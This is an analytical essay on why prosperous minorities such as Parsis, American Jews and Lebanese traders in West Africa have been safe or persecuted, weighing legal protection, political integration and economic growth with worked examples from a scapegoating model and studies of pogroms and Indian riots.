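The ruling came decades too late to explain American Jews' security, but the case is a good example of groups defending a rule for others that they might also need themselves. The Anti-Defamation League's *Shaare Tefila Congregation v Cobb Brief of Amici Curiae* (1986) had the support of the NAACP, the main black civil-rights organisation, and the American Civil Liberties Union. It also covered a companion case brought by a professor of Arab descent. The American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee filed a brief supporting the synagogue, although it disagreed with most Jewish organisations about Israel. The court ruled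 for the professor too, and the Federalist Society notes that the decision protected people of Arab ancestry even from discrimination by other Caucasians.

### Lebanese merchants and weak courts

Lebanese merchants grew rich without much of this protection. Most of them lacked full citizenship in the countries where they prospered, and winning in court could achieve little, as John Akar found in Sierra Leone. A minority can evidently grow rich without reliable courts.

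Over a longer period, however, the lack of legal protection cost them a great deal, as in Ghana's nationalisations of 1979 and the looting of shops in Ivory Coast. Courts sometimes helped. In 1971, for example, the High Court in Accra restored two transport owners' citizenship. It is hard to say how much of the damage stronger courts would have prevented, because the countries with weak courts were also poor and often unstable. Senegal, where the Lebanese seem to have been safest, is the only one of the six countries that has never had a successful coup.

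### German Jews before and after 1933

German Jews had much stronger legal protection than the Lebanese. They had been equal citizens throughout the country since 1871. The constitution of 1919 guaranteed them religious freedom and equal access to public office, and it promised compensation for expropriated property unless a national law provided otherwise. Courts sometimes sided with them. In 1929 a Nuremberg court sentenced Julius Streicher, publisher of the antisemitic weekly *Der Stürmer*, to two months in prison over stories claiming that Jews committed ritual murder.

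Hitler's government removed the main safeguards in under ten weeks. He became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 28 February, the day after a fire at the parliament building, an emergency decree suspended several basic rights, including the guarantee of property. On 23 March, while Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall, parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet pass laws that departed from the constitution. A civil-service law then dismissed Jewish professors, teachers and judges (Becker, Mukand and Yotzov, 2022, *Persecution, Pogroms and Genocide*).

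Parts of the old legal order slowed the persecution. President Hindenburg insisted on exemptions for war veterans, and the historian Saul Friedländer reports that 3,167 of Germany's 4,585 Jewish lawyers could keep practising in 1933. One of them, Ernst Fraenkel, worked in Berlin until 1938. In *The Dual State* (1941), he described a country where courts still settled ordinary disputes over contracts and debts, but political authorities could override the law whenever they chose.

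Judges also used ordinary law against Jews. The film director Eric Charell had a contract that let his studio withdraw if illness, death or a similar cause prevented him from working. In 1936 Germany's highest civil court held that being Jewish counted as a similar cause.

Even a general rule could be used to expropriate a minority. In 1931, before the Nazis took power, Germany introduced a 25 per cent tax on the assets of wealthy emigrants to stop capital leaving the country. After 1933, many of those forced to leave were Jews, and in 1934 the Nazis lowered the threshold so the tax reached many more of them. In November 1938 they openly targeted Jews, imposing a collective levy of a billion marks on them and banning them from retail trade.

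A government needs officials to carry out such measures. Dragu and Polborn argue that legal limits restrain a ruler when administrators delay carrying out policies that violate rights, since he may then prefer a lawful policy that they will carry out properly. But each administrator's choice depends on what the others do, so resistance can collapse if they all expect one another to obey. The 1933 civil-service law allowed the government to dismiss political opponents as well as Jews, and this removed many of the officials most likely to object.

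A capable bureaucracy could make a minority less secure. Becker and colleagues cite research by the economist Leander Heldring, who found many more deportations of Jews from German municipalities that had once been Prussian. He attributed the difference to Prussia's long history of efficient administration. Danish law could not have stopped the deportations in occupied Denmark, but about 90 per cent of Jews there survived, mainly because other Danes hid them and took them by boat to Sweden.

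### Law as a cause or a sign of political will

The Nazis destroyed the rule of law before they robbed the Jews, and a defender of the rule-of-law explanation could cite this in its favour. But any government that confiscates a minority's property by decree has stopped obeying general laws, so this defence makes the explanation nearly true by definition. It also doesn't explain why some governments keep obeying general laws.

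Comparisons across countries do not settle the matter. Becker and colleagues review several studies in which more democratic countries had fewer mass killings. They suggest that checks on government help, and that persecution is harder to sustain when power changes hands. But countries whose people are already tolerant may also find it easier to keep independent courts and fair elections, so the causation could run partly from tolerance to institutions.

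A constitution can prolong earlier goodwill by making promises hard to undo. The United States has amended its constitution only 27 times since 1789, while India has amended its own more than a hundred times since 1950. In 1973 India's Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not alter the constitution's "basic structure", but that protection did not cover the right to property. Even this safeguard depends on governments accepting the court's decisions.

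Law therefore seems to have contributed to the Parsis' and American Jews' security, but the different fates of Parsis and Sikhs, and the early fall in American antisemitism, suggest that the attitudes of politicians and the public mattered more. Courts could make a seizure slower and more expensive, and a delay may be enough when hostility is brief. The two transport owners in Accra won in court less than two months before soldiers overthrew the government that had rejected them. Hindenburg's exemptions protected some Jewish lawyers, but the Nazi government stayed in power and banned them from practising too in 1938.

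## Does political integration explain their security?

Parsis in independent India and Jews in the United States have had citizenship, the vote, public office and close ties with the people who govern. Most Lebanese in West Africa have had, at best, friends in government. This difference might explain why politicians who could have changed or ignored the law left Parsis and American Jews alone.

### When rulers sacrifice a rich minority

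Bramoullé and Morault built their scapegoating model to work out when a selfish government would let a crowd attack a rich minority. In the model, a small ruling elite collects rents, R, from sources such as minerals or foreign aid. A rich minority runs the formal economy and earns a total income of M. A poor majority earns P from small farms and street trading, which the government cannot tax.

The rulers first set a tax on the minority and may also pay the majority. The majority then chooses whether to keep the peace, attack the rulers or attack the minority. Violence destroys a share of the loot and the same share of the majority's own income. That share is low when people can easily act together, as they might after a failed harvest or a lost war.

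Suppose that R is 40, M is 100 and P is 300. Taxation wastes some money on administration and lost trade, and in this example the wasted fraction of M equals the tax rate squared. A 50 per cent tax collects 50 and wastes 25, so the rulers gain 25. No other rate gains them more, because beyond 50 per cent each extra unit of tax wastes more than it collects. The rulers end up with 65 and the minority with 50.

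If the majority seized everything the rulers had, it would hold 365, minus whatever the violence destroyed. The majority gains from revolt only if more than 300 of that survives, so the rulers are in danger when violence would destroy less than 65/365, or 17.8 per cent. If it would destroy more, they can tax as they like and pay the majority nothing.

If violence would destroy just under 17.8 per cent, the rulers buy peace by paying the majority exactly what it would gain from a revolt. At 17.5 per cent, for example, a revolt would leave the majority with 301.1, so a payment of 1.1 is enough. The less violence would destroy, the more the rulers must pay.

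The rulers can also make the minority the more attractive target by cutting the tax, which makes them poorer and the minority richer. With a 50 per cent tax, the crowd would attack the rulers, who have 65 against the minority's 50. The two are equally rich at the rate t that solves 100(1 − t) = 40 + 100(t − t²), which is 36.8 per cent. Each then has about 63.2, and by assumption the crowd attacks the minority in a tie. The rulers prefer this tax cut to buying peace when buying peace would leave them with less than 63.2, which happens when violence would destroy less than 17.3 per cent (63.2/365).

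| Share violence would destroy | Tax on minority | Payment to majority | Rulers end with | Minority ends with | Majority ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 65 | 50 | 300 |
| 17.5% | 50% | 1.1 | 63.9 | 50 | 301.1 |
| 10% | 36.8% | 0 | 63.2 | 0 | 326.9 |

In the last row, buying peace would have cost the rulers 28.5, while sacrificing the minority costs them less than 2. The minority loses all of its 63.2, but the majority gains only 26.9, because the violence destroys a tenth of the loot and a tenth of the majority's own income.

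The rulers buy peace only within a range half a percentage point wide because the minority is rich compared with the rulers' rents. If rents were 200, the rulers would be in danger whenever violence destroyed less than 42.9 per cent. They would sacrifice the minority only below 19 per cent, because they would first have to abolish the tax and give away 100 to become as poor a target as the minority. If rents were only 10, the minority would be richer than the rulers even after a 50 per cent tax, so the rulers would change nothing and the crowd would attack the minority whenever violence destroyed less than 14.3 per cent.

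Bramoullé and Morault compare a rich minority to a fuse. In their model, its presence means that rulers always survive, even when revolt is easy enough that they would otherwise have to flee. This gives a dictator a reason to invite foreign traders in and to keep them apart from everyone else.

Events in Kenya in 1982 look much like this model. President Daniel arap Moi had steered profitable business to a few Indians, but after shortages of rice and flour he accused Indians of hoarding goods and smuggling out currency. That August, during a failed coup, looters robbed many Indian homes and shops. Moi stayed in power for another twenty years. However, he deflected anger with speeches, whereas the rulers in the model use taxes and payments.

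### What intermarriage changes

In an extension of the model, some rulers marry into the minority. Husbands and wives care about each other's income, so the rulers as a group put some weight on what the minority keeps. That weight is β = αf / (1 + α(1 − f)), where f is the share of rulers with a spouse from the minority and α is how much people value a spouse's income compared with their own. If α is one half and 27 per cent of rulers have a spouse from the minority, β is about 0.1.

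With that weight, the rulers in the example prefer a tax of 45 per cent, and they sacrifice the minority only when violence would destroy less than about 15.8 per cent, down from 17.3. The minority is only slightly safer, even though more than a quarter of the rulers have married into it.

The rulers also keep the peace differently. When they are the likelier target, they cut the minority's tax instead of paying the majority, because their in-laws in the minority gain from the cut. When the minority is the likelier target, the rulers protect it by raising its tax so that a crowd has less to steal, though the minority might find this hard to tell from extortion.

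Bramoullé and Morault find that marriage between the minority and the poor majority also makes violence less likely, and they illustrate this with Madagascar. The descendants of nineteenth-century Chinese migrants there are mostly Catholic, often marry Malagasy people and use the municipal cemetery. The Karana, whose ancestors came from India, marry among themselves and keep their own religions. Kidnappers and looters target the Karana more. Bramoullé and Morault describe the two groups as similarly wealthy but also cite an estimate that Indians own 50 to 60 per cent of the economy, so the Karana may be targeted more because they are richer.

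The model covers only dictatorships, so nobody in it can vote a government out. Its minority is also passive, whereas real minorities lobby, bribe, arm themselves or leave. Bramoullé and Morault reply that an autocrat determined to sacrifice a minority could usually do so anyway. The model also covers only a single period, so the rulers never count the taxes they would lose in later years. It fits the Lebanese under West African strongmen best, but does little to explain the security of Parsis or American Jews, who lived under elected governments.

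### Parsis in the Congress

Three Parsis, Dadabhai Naoroji, Pherozeshah Mehta and Dinsha Wacha, led the Indian National Congress through its first decades. Naoroji was also the first Indian elected to the British Parliament. In 1909 Gandhi called the Parsis the community "which holds power in India".

Gandhi had personal reasons to value the Parsis. Patel describes how Parsis supported his campaigns for Indian rights in South Africa, although only about a hundred of them lived there. One of them, the merchant Rustomji Gorkhodu, repeatedly went to jail with him. In June 1921 the Parsi industrialist Ardeshir Godrej gave a Congress fund its largest donation up to then, and the British cancelled further government orders for his safes. Gandhi estimated that Parsis had given about 400,000 rupees by the end of July.

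None of this stopped Gandhi's followers from attacking Parsis that November. The Parsis were friends with the movement's leaders, but not with the crowds. These ties may have mattered more afterwards, when Gandhi worked hard to win the community back.

Parsis also gave up a request for guaranteed political representation, and other Indians noticed. Under British rule, some religious groups had reserved seats in the legislatures, and Muslims voted separately for their own representatives. In 1947, while the Constituent Assembly was drafting India's constitution, the businessman Sir Homi Mody asked for guaranteed Parsi representation. A sub-committee was willing to grant it, but several members told him that such an advanced community would win seats anyway. Mody withdrew the request on condition that Parsis could raise it again if they did not win proper representation.

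By May 1949, after the massacres that accompanied the partition of India, the Constituent Assembly of India was ready to abolish reserved seats for every religious minority. Its *Constituent Assembly Debates* (1949) record R. K. Sidhwa, a Parsi member, speaking in favour. He said that his community had never demanded "any special political rights or privileges" and that the majority had sometimes been "more than generous". He did not mention Mody's request, though Mody had dropped it before it caused a quarrel.

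The Parsis gave up very little, since seats in proportion to population would have given them less than a fifth of one seat in a parliament of about 500. But the gesture showed trust in the majority at a time when many Hindus saw separate representation as the first step towards partition. It also answered the charge, which Bonacich thought middleman minorities always face, that their solidarity is a kind of disloyalty.

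Sikhs made the same choice, but it did not protect them. In the same debate Hukam Singh, a Sikh member, supported the end of reserved seats while warning that it put the majority to "a severe test". When mobs killed Sikhs in Delhi 35 years later, India's president, Zail Singh, was a Sikh. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but his position shows that a member of a minority can hold a country's highest office while the minority is still in danger.

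Parsis kept prominent positions after independence. Sam Manekshaw commanded the army in the 1971 war with Pakistan. Indira Gandhi had married a Parsi, Feroze Gandhi, in 1942, and their son Rajiv became prime minister in 1984. This is the kind of family tie that the intermarriage extension describes, but it was an exception. Orthodox Parsis have discouraged marriage to outsiders for generations, yet the community has been safe, so intermarriage cannot explain much of its security.

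### When Indian politicians protect minorities

The most detailed evidence on votes and violence concerns India's Muslims. In *Votes and Violence* (2004), the political scientist Steven Wilkinson argues that electoral competition can cause or prevent riots, depending on whose votes the government needs.

In a town, an election is usually a race between two parties. One may represent upper-caste Hindus while the other relies on Muslims, and whichever attracts the remaining Hindus wins. A provocative march or a riot can persuade those voters to think of themselves as Hindus first, so politicians have the most reason to start trouble where the race is closest.

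The state government controls the police, so whether the trouble spreads depends on it. In *Communal Riots in India*, Wilkinson (2005) argues that even badly run states can stop a riot if ministers give the order. Ministers have reason to do so if Muslims vote for their party or a coalition partner, or if so many parties compete that their own may later need an alliance with one that has Muslim support. Using data on major state elections from 1961 to 1995, he found that states with more parties had fewer Hindu–Muslim riots, after allowing for social and economic conditions and earlier violence.

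In 2002 India's 15 major states had an average of 4.4 effective parties, a count that gives small parties less weight. Only Andhra Pradesh, Himachal Pradesh and Gujarat had fewer than three. Mobs killed about a thousand people in Gujarat that year, most of them Muslims. The other two states had no comparable massacre, so a lack of party competition may remove a reason to protect a minority without giving anyone a reason to attack it.

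The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney objected that many deadly riots happened under the Congress party, which often relied on Muslim votes. He gives more weight to local clubs, unions and business associations with both Hindu and Muslim members. Wilkinson replied that his theory was never about one party, and that Congress politicians had both prevented and encouraged riots.

Nellis, Weaver and Rosenzweig (2016), in *Do Parties Matter for Ethnic Violence*, found a clearer party effect by comparing places where Congress candidates narrowly won with places where they narrowly lost. Narrow Congress wins reduced rioting, apparently because the candidates depended on local Muslim votes and feared that a riot would split the electorate by religion. If Congress had lost every close state race between 1962 and 2000, India would have had about 11 per cent more riots. This is good evidence that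 votes matter, since chance largely decides who wins a close race.

Muslims, however, are about a seventh of India's population and poorer than average. Among prosperous minorities, Wilkinson's argument applies best to large ones, such as the Chinese of Malaysia, which he lists among the countries where coalition politics protects minorities. It cannot explain the security of the Parsis, because no state government has ever needed their votes. All the Parsis in India would fill only a seventh of an average constituency in Uttar Pradesh, the country's most populous state, which he puts at about 400,000 people. At most they benefited indirectly, when governments that wanted Muslim votes kept the peace in the cities where they lived.

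### Jewish voters and officials in the United States

American Jews have enough votes to matter in some places, but for much of their history influential friends mattered more. In 1862 Jews were only about half of one per cent of the population. That December, during the Civil War, General Ulysses Grant blamed Jews for illegal cotton trading and ordered all of them out of a military district covering parts of Tennessee, Mississippi and Kentucky. Cesar Kaskel, a merchant expelled from Paducah, Kentucky, went to Washington, where a congressman from Ohio took him to see President Lincoln. Lincoln had the order revoked less than three weeks after Grant issued it.

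The 1930s are harder to reconcile with the idea that political integration brings security. American Jews voted heavily for Franklin Roosevelt, who made Henry Morgenthau his treasury secretary and put Felix Frankfurter on the Supreme Court. Roosevelt's enemies called his programme the "Jew Deal", and hostility to Jews grew throughout his presidency. Jewish voters also could not get the country to admit many refugees from Nazi Germany. A 1939 bill to let in 20,000 children failed in Congress.

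Yet the hostility did not lead to laws against Jews who were already citizens, although millions of Americans might have supported such laws. Jewish votes probably helped. Many Jews lived in New York, which then had more votes in presidential elections than any other state, so a party that attacked them risked losing the state. Their influence was enough to prevent persecution, but not to make them popular or to rescue their relatives abroad.

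After 1945, it is hard to separate the causes of Jewish political success from its effects. In 1937 only 46 per cent of Americans told Gallup they would vote for a well-qualified Jewish candidate for president, and by 1965 about 80 per cent would. Jews won more offices largely because fewer other Americans objected to them, though Jewish politicians could then help to keep antisemitism disreputable. Jews had already had the vote for generations, so the vote cannot explain why hostility fell when it did.

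### How the Chinese became Thai

The Chinese in Thailand became secure mainly by joining the majority, and the government forced some of that change on them. In his 1914 essay "The Jews of the Orient", King Vajiravudh described the Chinese as a greater threat to his kingdom than Jews were to Europe. With laws passed in 1918 and 1921, the government began to use schools to promote Thai nationalism.

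The harshest measures came under Field Marshal Phibun, who ruled from 1938 to 1944 and again from 1948 to 1957. According to ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, he announced in 1939 that he would close every Chinese school, and a 1941 law reserved jobs for Thai citizens. Country Studies' *Phibun and the Nationalist Regime* adds that his government restricted Chinese immigration and deported Chinese opium addicts. Before dawn on 15 June 1948, police raided Chinese schools, associations and newspapers in Bangkok and arrested about sixty people. Many were communists, so the raids were not purely anti-Chinese. The authorities closed as many as 104 Chinese schools between 1948 and 1966.

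Becoming Thai was a way out of these restrictions. Tungkeunkunt's *Report on Major English and Thai Language scholarship on Thailand's ethnic Chinese* summarises the anthropologist William Skinner's comparison of Thailand with Java. Thailand was never a colony and its elite was Thai, so an ambitious Chinese family had reason to become Thai. Java had Dutch rulers, so a Chinese family there gained nothing by becoming Javanese. The Dutch also restricted where Chinese people could live, while the Chinese in Thailand could settle even in remote villages. Thai Buddhism was also easier for them to adopt than Javanese Islam. Skinner concluded that the grandchildren of Chinese immigrants to Thailand became Thai if they did not have a Chinese education.

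Later researchers thought he had exaggerated. Tungkeunkunt cites Cristina Szanton, who found that people of mixed descent in one industrial town mostly married one another, and that many small shopkeepers wanted to send their children to school in Taiwan. But Chaloemtiarana (2014), whose father's great-grandfather was Chinese, writes that after four generations his father, aunts and uncles had "complete amnesia" about their Chinese ancestry.

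The financial crisis that began in Thailand in July 1997 spread to Indonesia, where it ended in the anti-Chinese riots of May 1998. Thailand had no such riots, and Chuan Leekpai, who became prime minister that November, was of Chinese descent. The comparison supports the view that assimilation protected Thailand's Chinese, but does not prove it, because the two countries also differed in other ways. Indonesia's economy shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998 and Thailand's by about 8 per cent, and Thailand changed its government peacefully.

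Thai rulers also needed Chinese money. *Surface Repression, Substantive Compromise* (2026) argues that Phibun's government publicly attacked Chinese schools and newspapers but left the core of Chinese business alone, because the government depended on Chinese capital and trading networks and was too weak to replace them. If that is right, Chinese property was fairly safe before assimilation was complete.

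Many families that assimilated gave up their names, language and schools, some of them under pressure. But Parsis and American Jews became secure while remaining distinct communities.

### When a patron falls

Ties to a single ruler can become dangerous. In Indonesia, President Suharto gave the Chinese businessman Sudono Salim franchises in banking, flour milling and telecommunications. Bramoullé and Morault, drawing on Chua, report that Suharto played golf every week with Salim and other Chinese cronies, who went into business with his children. Suharto suppressed an anti-Chinese labour movement in 1994 and jailed a journalist who had published an anti-Chinese article.

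Most Chinese Indonesians had no such access. Suharto's government banned Chinese-language schools and public Chinese festivals, and it kept the Chinese out of politics. When he fell, rioters burned Salim's house, but they also attacked shopkeepers who had never met him. Bramoullé and Morault suggest that when people see rulers and a rich minority as one group, the rulers can no longer sacrifice the minority to save themselves, and both become targets. Their formal results assume few marriages between the two groups, so this is an interpretation of 1998 rather than a result of their model.

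A patron's loss of power did less harm in Thailand. Chin Sophonpanich, who ran Bangkok Bank, was close to the police chief Phao Sriyanon. After a coup drove Phao abroad in 1957, Chin had to move to Hong Kong for several years. The bank protected itself by making one of the new rulers, General Praphas Charusathien, its chairman. It survived, and no crowd attacked other Chinese.

The Lebanese relied on patrons because most of them could not vote. Jamil Sahid Mohamed, the son of a Lebanese father and an African mother, was the richest businessman in Sierra Leone in the 1970s and 1980s. He made his fortune in diamonds under President Siaka Stevens, who retired in 1985. Two years later, the next government linked Mohamed to a coup plot, and he went into exile. In Ivory Coast in 2011, attackers punished ordinary Lebanese for supposed ties to the losing side, though many of them had never had any.

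Even so, most Lebanese communities lasted for generations without the vote, which suggests that a minority can survive without political integration if it accepts frequent losses. Integration doesn't guarantee security either, since German Jews had voted, held office and married other Germans for decades before 1933. It seems to help most when a minority has friends on every side of politics. A Parsi or an American Jew could support the opposition without endangering the whole community if the opposition lost. Omar Captan, by contrast, had to leave Ghana after lending his house to a friend's opposition party.

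## Does economic growth explain their security?

If a prosperous minority has friends in every political party, they can restrain the government, but they may not be able to stop a hungry crowd from attacking the minority. Economic growth might protect the minority by giving its neighbours less reason to join in.

That argument mixes three different claims. People in a richer majority may have more to lose from violence. People whose lives are improving may resent other people's success less. Or growth may not matter in itself, and crowds may attack only when incomes suddenly fall. A rich country whose economy has stopped growing should be safe for a minority if the majority's wealth protects it, but dangerous if people need to feel that they are getting ahead. A poor country that grows slowly and steadily should be safe mainly if the danger comes from sudden falls in income.

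### What a richer majority would lose by rioting

In Bramoullé and Morault's scapegoating model, the rulers had rents of 40, the minority earned 100 and the majority earned 300. If the majority's income doubles to 600 and nothing else changes, the rulers are in danger only when violence would destroy less than 9.8 per cent of the loot and of the majority's own income (65/665), down from 17.8 per cent. They sacrifice the minority only when violence would destroy less than 9.5 per cent (63.2/665), down from 17.3 per cent.

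Growth in the majority's income makes the minority safer because rioters then have more to lose. Suppose violence destroys a tenth of everything. A majority that earns 300 loses 30 of its own income but takes 56.9 from the minority, for a net gain of 26.9. A majority that earns 600 would lose 60 to take the same 56.9, so it doesn't riot. The rulers then don't need to pay the majority or offer it a victim.

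This protection depends on whose income grows.

| Change from the original example | Crowd attacks the minority if violence would destroy less than |
|---|---|
| None | 17.3% |
| Majority's income doubles | 9.5% |
| All incomes double, including the rulers' rents | 17.3% |
| Only the minority's income doubles | 25.0% |
| Majority's income falls by a third | 23.9% |

If everyone's income doubles, what the majority could loot grows as fast as what it could lose, so the minority is no safer than before. If only the minority's income doubles, the minority ends up richer than the rulers even after a 50 per cent tax, so the crowd targets it without any encouragement. A slump that hits only the majority is nearly as dangerous for the minority.

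The calculation treats the majority as one person who weighs the gains and losses. But rioters may own very little, and a young man without a job loses almost nothing when a riot shuts the shops. Growth that doesn't reach people like him may raise the majority's average income without making a riot less likely. The model also doesn't explain how often the losses from violence fall low enough to make it worthwhile.

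### Why growth might reduce resentment

In a 2005 book, the economist Benjamin Friedman made the best-known case that growth makes people more tolerant. He summarised the reasoning in a lecture, *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (Friedman, 2006). People judge how well they live by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them. Only the first comparison can favour everyone at once. If people care less about their rank when they are living better than they used to, growth will make them more relaxed about a neighbour who overtakes them.

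Plenty of evidence shows that people make both comparisons, but Friedman conceded that it was "simply an assumption" that success in one makes the other less urgent. He also required the gains from growth to reach most of the population. From 2000 to 2004 the American economy grew by 2.6 per cent a year, but the median income failed to keep up with inflation, so by his standard most Americans were not getting those gains.

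People sometimes tolerate others' success even when their own incomes have not risen. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) compares this to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. A driver stuck in the left lane cheers up when the right lane starts to move, because he expects his turn to come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, he eventually becomes furious. In a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's shanty towns, nearly half the residents said their situation had worsened over five years, yet most still thought industrial growth had benefited people like them.

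Hirschman and Rothschild thought this patience would be weak or absent where one ethnic or religious group, or foreigners, took most of the gains. The people left behind would suspect exploitation almost from the start. Even without a downturn, they could turn against the winners because they had waited too long. If that is right, a boom that mainly enriches a minority could make that minority less safe.

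### Crop failures and pogroms in the Russian Empire

The most detailed evidence on sudden falls in income comes from Grosfeld and colleagues' study of pogroms in the Pale of Settlement. They compared each of 576 map squares with itself over time. They identified crop failures mainly from reconstructed temperatures, because an extremely hot spring cut a province's grain harvest by about 20 per cent. The temperature data did not show the drought before the pogroms of 1881, so they used records of government grain relief for 1880 to 1882.

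During political turmoil, a local crop failure raised the chance of a pogrom in a grid square by 2.9 percentage points that year. A sharp rise in grain prices, which followed crop failures in the main grain-growing areas, raised it by 3.8 points. Both effects were large compared with the average risk of 0.5 per cent a year. In calm periods, equally severe shocks of either kind had no effect.

Turmoil without a rise in grain prices added only about 0.9 points. That effect disappears if high prices hurt people for a year longer than the main analysis assumes, as they may have in 1905. Economic and political trouble were therefore far more dangerous together than apart. But even when they coincided, a typical square had only about a one in twenty chance of a pogrom that year.

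A breakdown in policing could explain the pogroms in the years after the 1917 revolution, but not the earlier waves. In 1881 the authorities arrested 3,675 people for taking part in pogroms. Grosfeld and colleagues also checked theft, murder and arson between 1900 and 1912 and found no similar pattern, so the pogroms were not just part of a general rise in crime.

They argue that credit was the cause. When harvests failed in politically stable times, Jewish moneylenders and grain traders postponed or forgave debts because they wanted to keep the peasants' business. Political turmoil made that business uncertain. After the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881, for example, peasants feared that his successor would bring back serfdom. Lenders then wanted immediate repayment from peasants who had just lost a harvest and could not pay.

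The places where pogroms happened fit this account. When turmoil, a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided, the estimated chance of a pogrom was about zero where Jews had the smallest share of moneylending and grain trading, and 12.5 per cent where they did all of it. Their share of the trade in non-agricultural goods made no difference. Grosfeld and colleagues take this as evidence against scapegoating, since a crowd looking for any Jew to blame would not care about his trade. Bramoullé and Morault suggest that lenders and grain dealers may simply have been richer than other Jewish traders, but Grosfeld and colleagues know of no evidence for this.

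The Jews of the Pale were mostly poor, so these results are better evidence about middlemen than about wealth. The results still help explain why the Lebanese have been more exposed than the other two groups. Lebanese traders lent to farmers before the harvest, whereas few Parsis in independent India or Jews in the postwar United States made a living that way.

### Which group gained before Hindu–Muslim riots

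In India, short-term growth seems to reduce riots. *Economic Growth and Ethnic Violence* (Bohlken and Sergenti, 2010) studied Hindu–Muslim riots in 15 states between 1982 and 1995. When a state's growth rate was one percentage point higher, it had over 5 per cent fewer riots. At that rate, a state whose growth slowed by five points would have nearly 30 per cent more. Richer states were no more peaceful than poorer ones, which counts against the idea that a majority's wealth protects a minority.

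Riots can also slow growth, so Bohlken and Sergenti used changes in rainfall to isolate changes in growth that riots could not have caused, and found a similar result. This method works only if rain affects riots through the economy alone, but heavy rain may also keep crowds indoors.

Mitra and Ray (2013), in *Implications of an Economic Theory of Conflict*, examined whether Hindu–Muslim violence in India depended on which group was gaining economically. They divided most of the country into 55 regions and used household surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94 to measure average spending by Hindus and by Muslims. They counted the people killed or injured in Hindu–Muslim riots in the five years after each survey. A 1 per cent rise in Muslim spending was associated with 3 to 5 per cent more casualties, while a 1 per cent rise in Hindu spending was associated with 3 to 7 per cent fewer.

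If both groups' spending rose by 1 per cent, the effects would largely cancel out, with the main estimates ranging from about 2 per cent fewer casualties to about 2 per cent more. Growth seems to reduce violence most when it goes to the likely attackers.

Mitra and Ray explain this with a model in which an attacker compares the loot with the working time he would give up. As a group gets richer, its members become more tempting to rob and have less reason to rob others. The data do not record who started each riot, so Mitra and Ray infer from the results that Hindus were more often the attackers. Other figures support this inference. In 526 incidents between 1985 and 1987, in ten states where Muslims were 12 per cent of the population, Muslims suffered 60 per cent of the deaths and 73 per cent of the property damage.

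Some scholars of Indian riots doubt that economic rivalry causes them. Steven Wilkinson pointed out that looters may rob Muslim shops during a riot that began for other reasons. Mitra and Ray partly answer this objection by showing that Muslim spending rose before the violence. Their results also hold when they account for the strength of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party. But their study has only 129 observations, and in one version of the analysis the link between Muslim spending and violence disappears when they count only deaths.

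It is unclear whether the same would be true of the Parsis, because India's Muslims were poorer than Hindus on average. In the model, poor people rely on neighbours to defend them, which gets more expensive as the whole group's income rises. Rich people can buy guns, walls and guards, whose cost doesn't rise in the same way. The Parsis of Bombay could afford that kind of defence, and nearly doubled their gun licences after the 1921 riots. In the model, therefore, gains for a group that is already rich could make it either safer or less safe.

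### Growth and hostility in the three cases

The United States seems at first to show growth bringing tolerance. Real median family income roughly doubled between 1947 and 1973, the years when colleges, companies and clubs opened to Jews. Friedman's *Economic Growth and the Moral Society* lists the quarter-century after World War II among the periods when shared prosperity widened Americans' freedoms.

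But open hostility to Jews had already fallen sharply by 1950, before most of that growth. American output shrank by more than a tenth in 1946 as war production ended, and another recession began in 1948. People suffered less than these figures suggest, since jobs were plentiful and civilians could again buy cars and houses. Relief that the Depression had not returned may have improved people's mood. Still, the long boom came too late to start the decline in hostility. It probably helped to keep the decline going by paying for the colleges and suburbs where Jews and other Americans mixed.

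Earlier decades also fit Friedman's account imperfectly. He attributes the Ku Klux Klan's revival and the discriminatory immigration laws of the 1920s to stagnation. Farmers did badly in that decade, but the economy as a whole boomed, and Harvard and other institutions that benefited began to limit Jewish admissions. Friedman treats the 1930s as an exception because American democracy grew stronger during the Depression, perhaps because so many people felt they were in trouble together. But antisemitism increased, so for Jews the decade fit his general rule.

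Later slumps harmed Jews less than Friedman's theory would suggest. He reports that median family income, in roughly 2010 prices, was $63,400 in 2000, $63,700 in 2007 and $61,500 in 2008. Yet the FBI's count of anti-Jewish hate crimes fell from about 1,000 in 2008 to about 600 in 2014. It rose again after 2015, when incomes were finally growing. These figures give no sign that the recession made Jews less safe, though resentment may take years to build up and many police forces report hate crimes poorly.

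India is a clearer test because the Parsis were safe there without much growth. Between 1950 and 1980, income per head grew by only a little over 1 per cent a year. Output fell during the drought of 1965 and by about 5 per cent in 1979–80, when another drought coincided with a rise in oil prices. Nobody attacked the Parsis as a group in any of these years. Growth later became much faster, but Hindu–Muslim riots rose from an average of 16 a year between 1950 and 1981 to more than 48 a year between 1982 and 1995, according to Mitra and Ray. Politics may explain much of that increase, but faster growth did not prevent it.

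Ivory Coast fits the growth explanation best. Its economy grew by about 7 per cent a year in the two decades after independence, when the Lebanese were most welcome. Hirschman and Rothschild expected early resentment where foreigners earned a large share of the profits, as the Lebanese did. Resentment probably stayed mild partly because many Ivorian farmers were also earning more from cocoa and coffee.

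Income per head then fell by more than a third between about 1980 and 1993, and in 1989 the government halved the price it paid farmers for cocoa. Hostility to the Lebanese grew during this slump, with accusations from politicians, some looting and the tax sweep of 1992. But the second sweep, in 1996, came two years into a recovery, so hard times cannot fully explain the hostility.

More than a decade of falling incomes led to nothing as serious as the attacks of 2004 and 2011, which came after a coup in 1999 and a civil war that began in 2002. The economy shrank in 2011, but mainly because of the fighting that followed the disputed election. This resembles the pattern in the Pale of Settlement, where economic trouble became much more dangerous when people also doubted who would govern them.

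### Growth or the absence of collapse

The Parsis stayed safe through thirty years of slow growth, which suggests that avoiding a collapse matters more than growing fast. The Asian financial crisis is further evidence. Indonesia and Thailand had both grown quickly for years, but crowds attacked the Chinese only in Indonesia, where the slump was deeper and the government was falling.

Growth still helps indirectly, because slumps can bring down governments, as the crisis helped to do in Indonesia, and can bring persecutors to power. The Nazis won less than 3 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work. The United States had a comparably severe slump, but its voters chose Roosevelt. Friedman's idea of a shared sinking ship does not explain the difference, since most Germans were suffering too.

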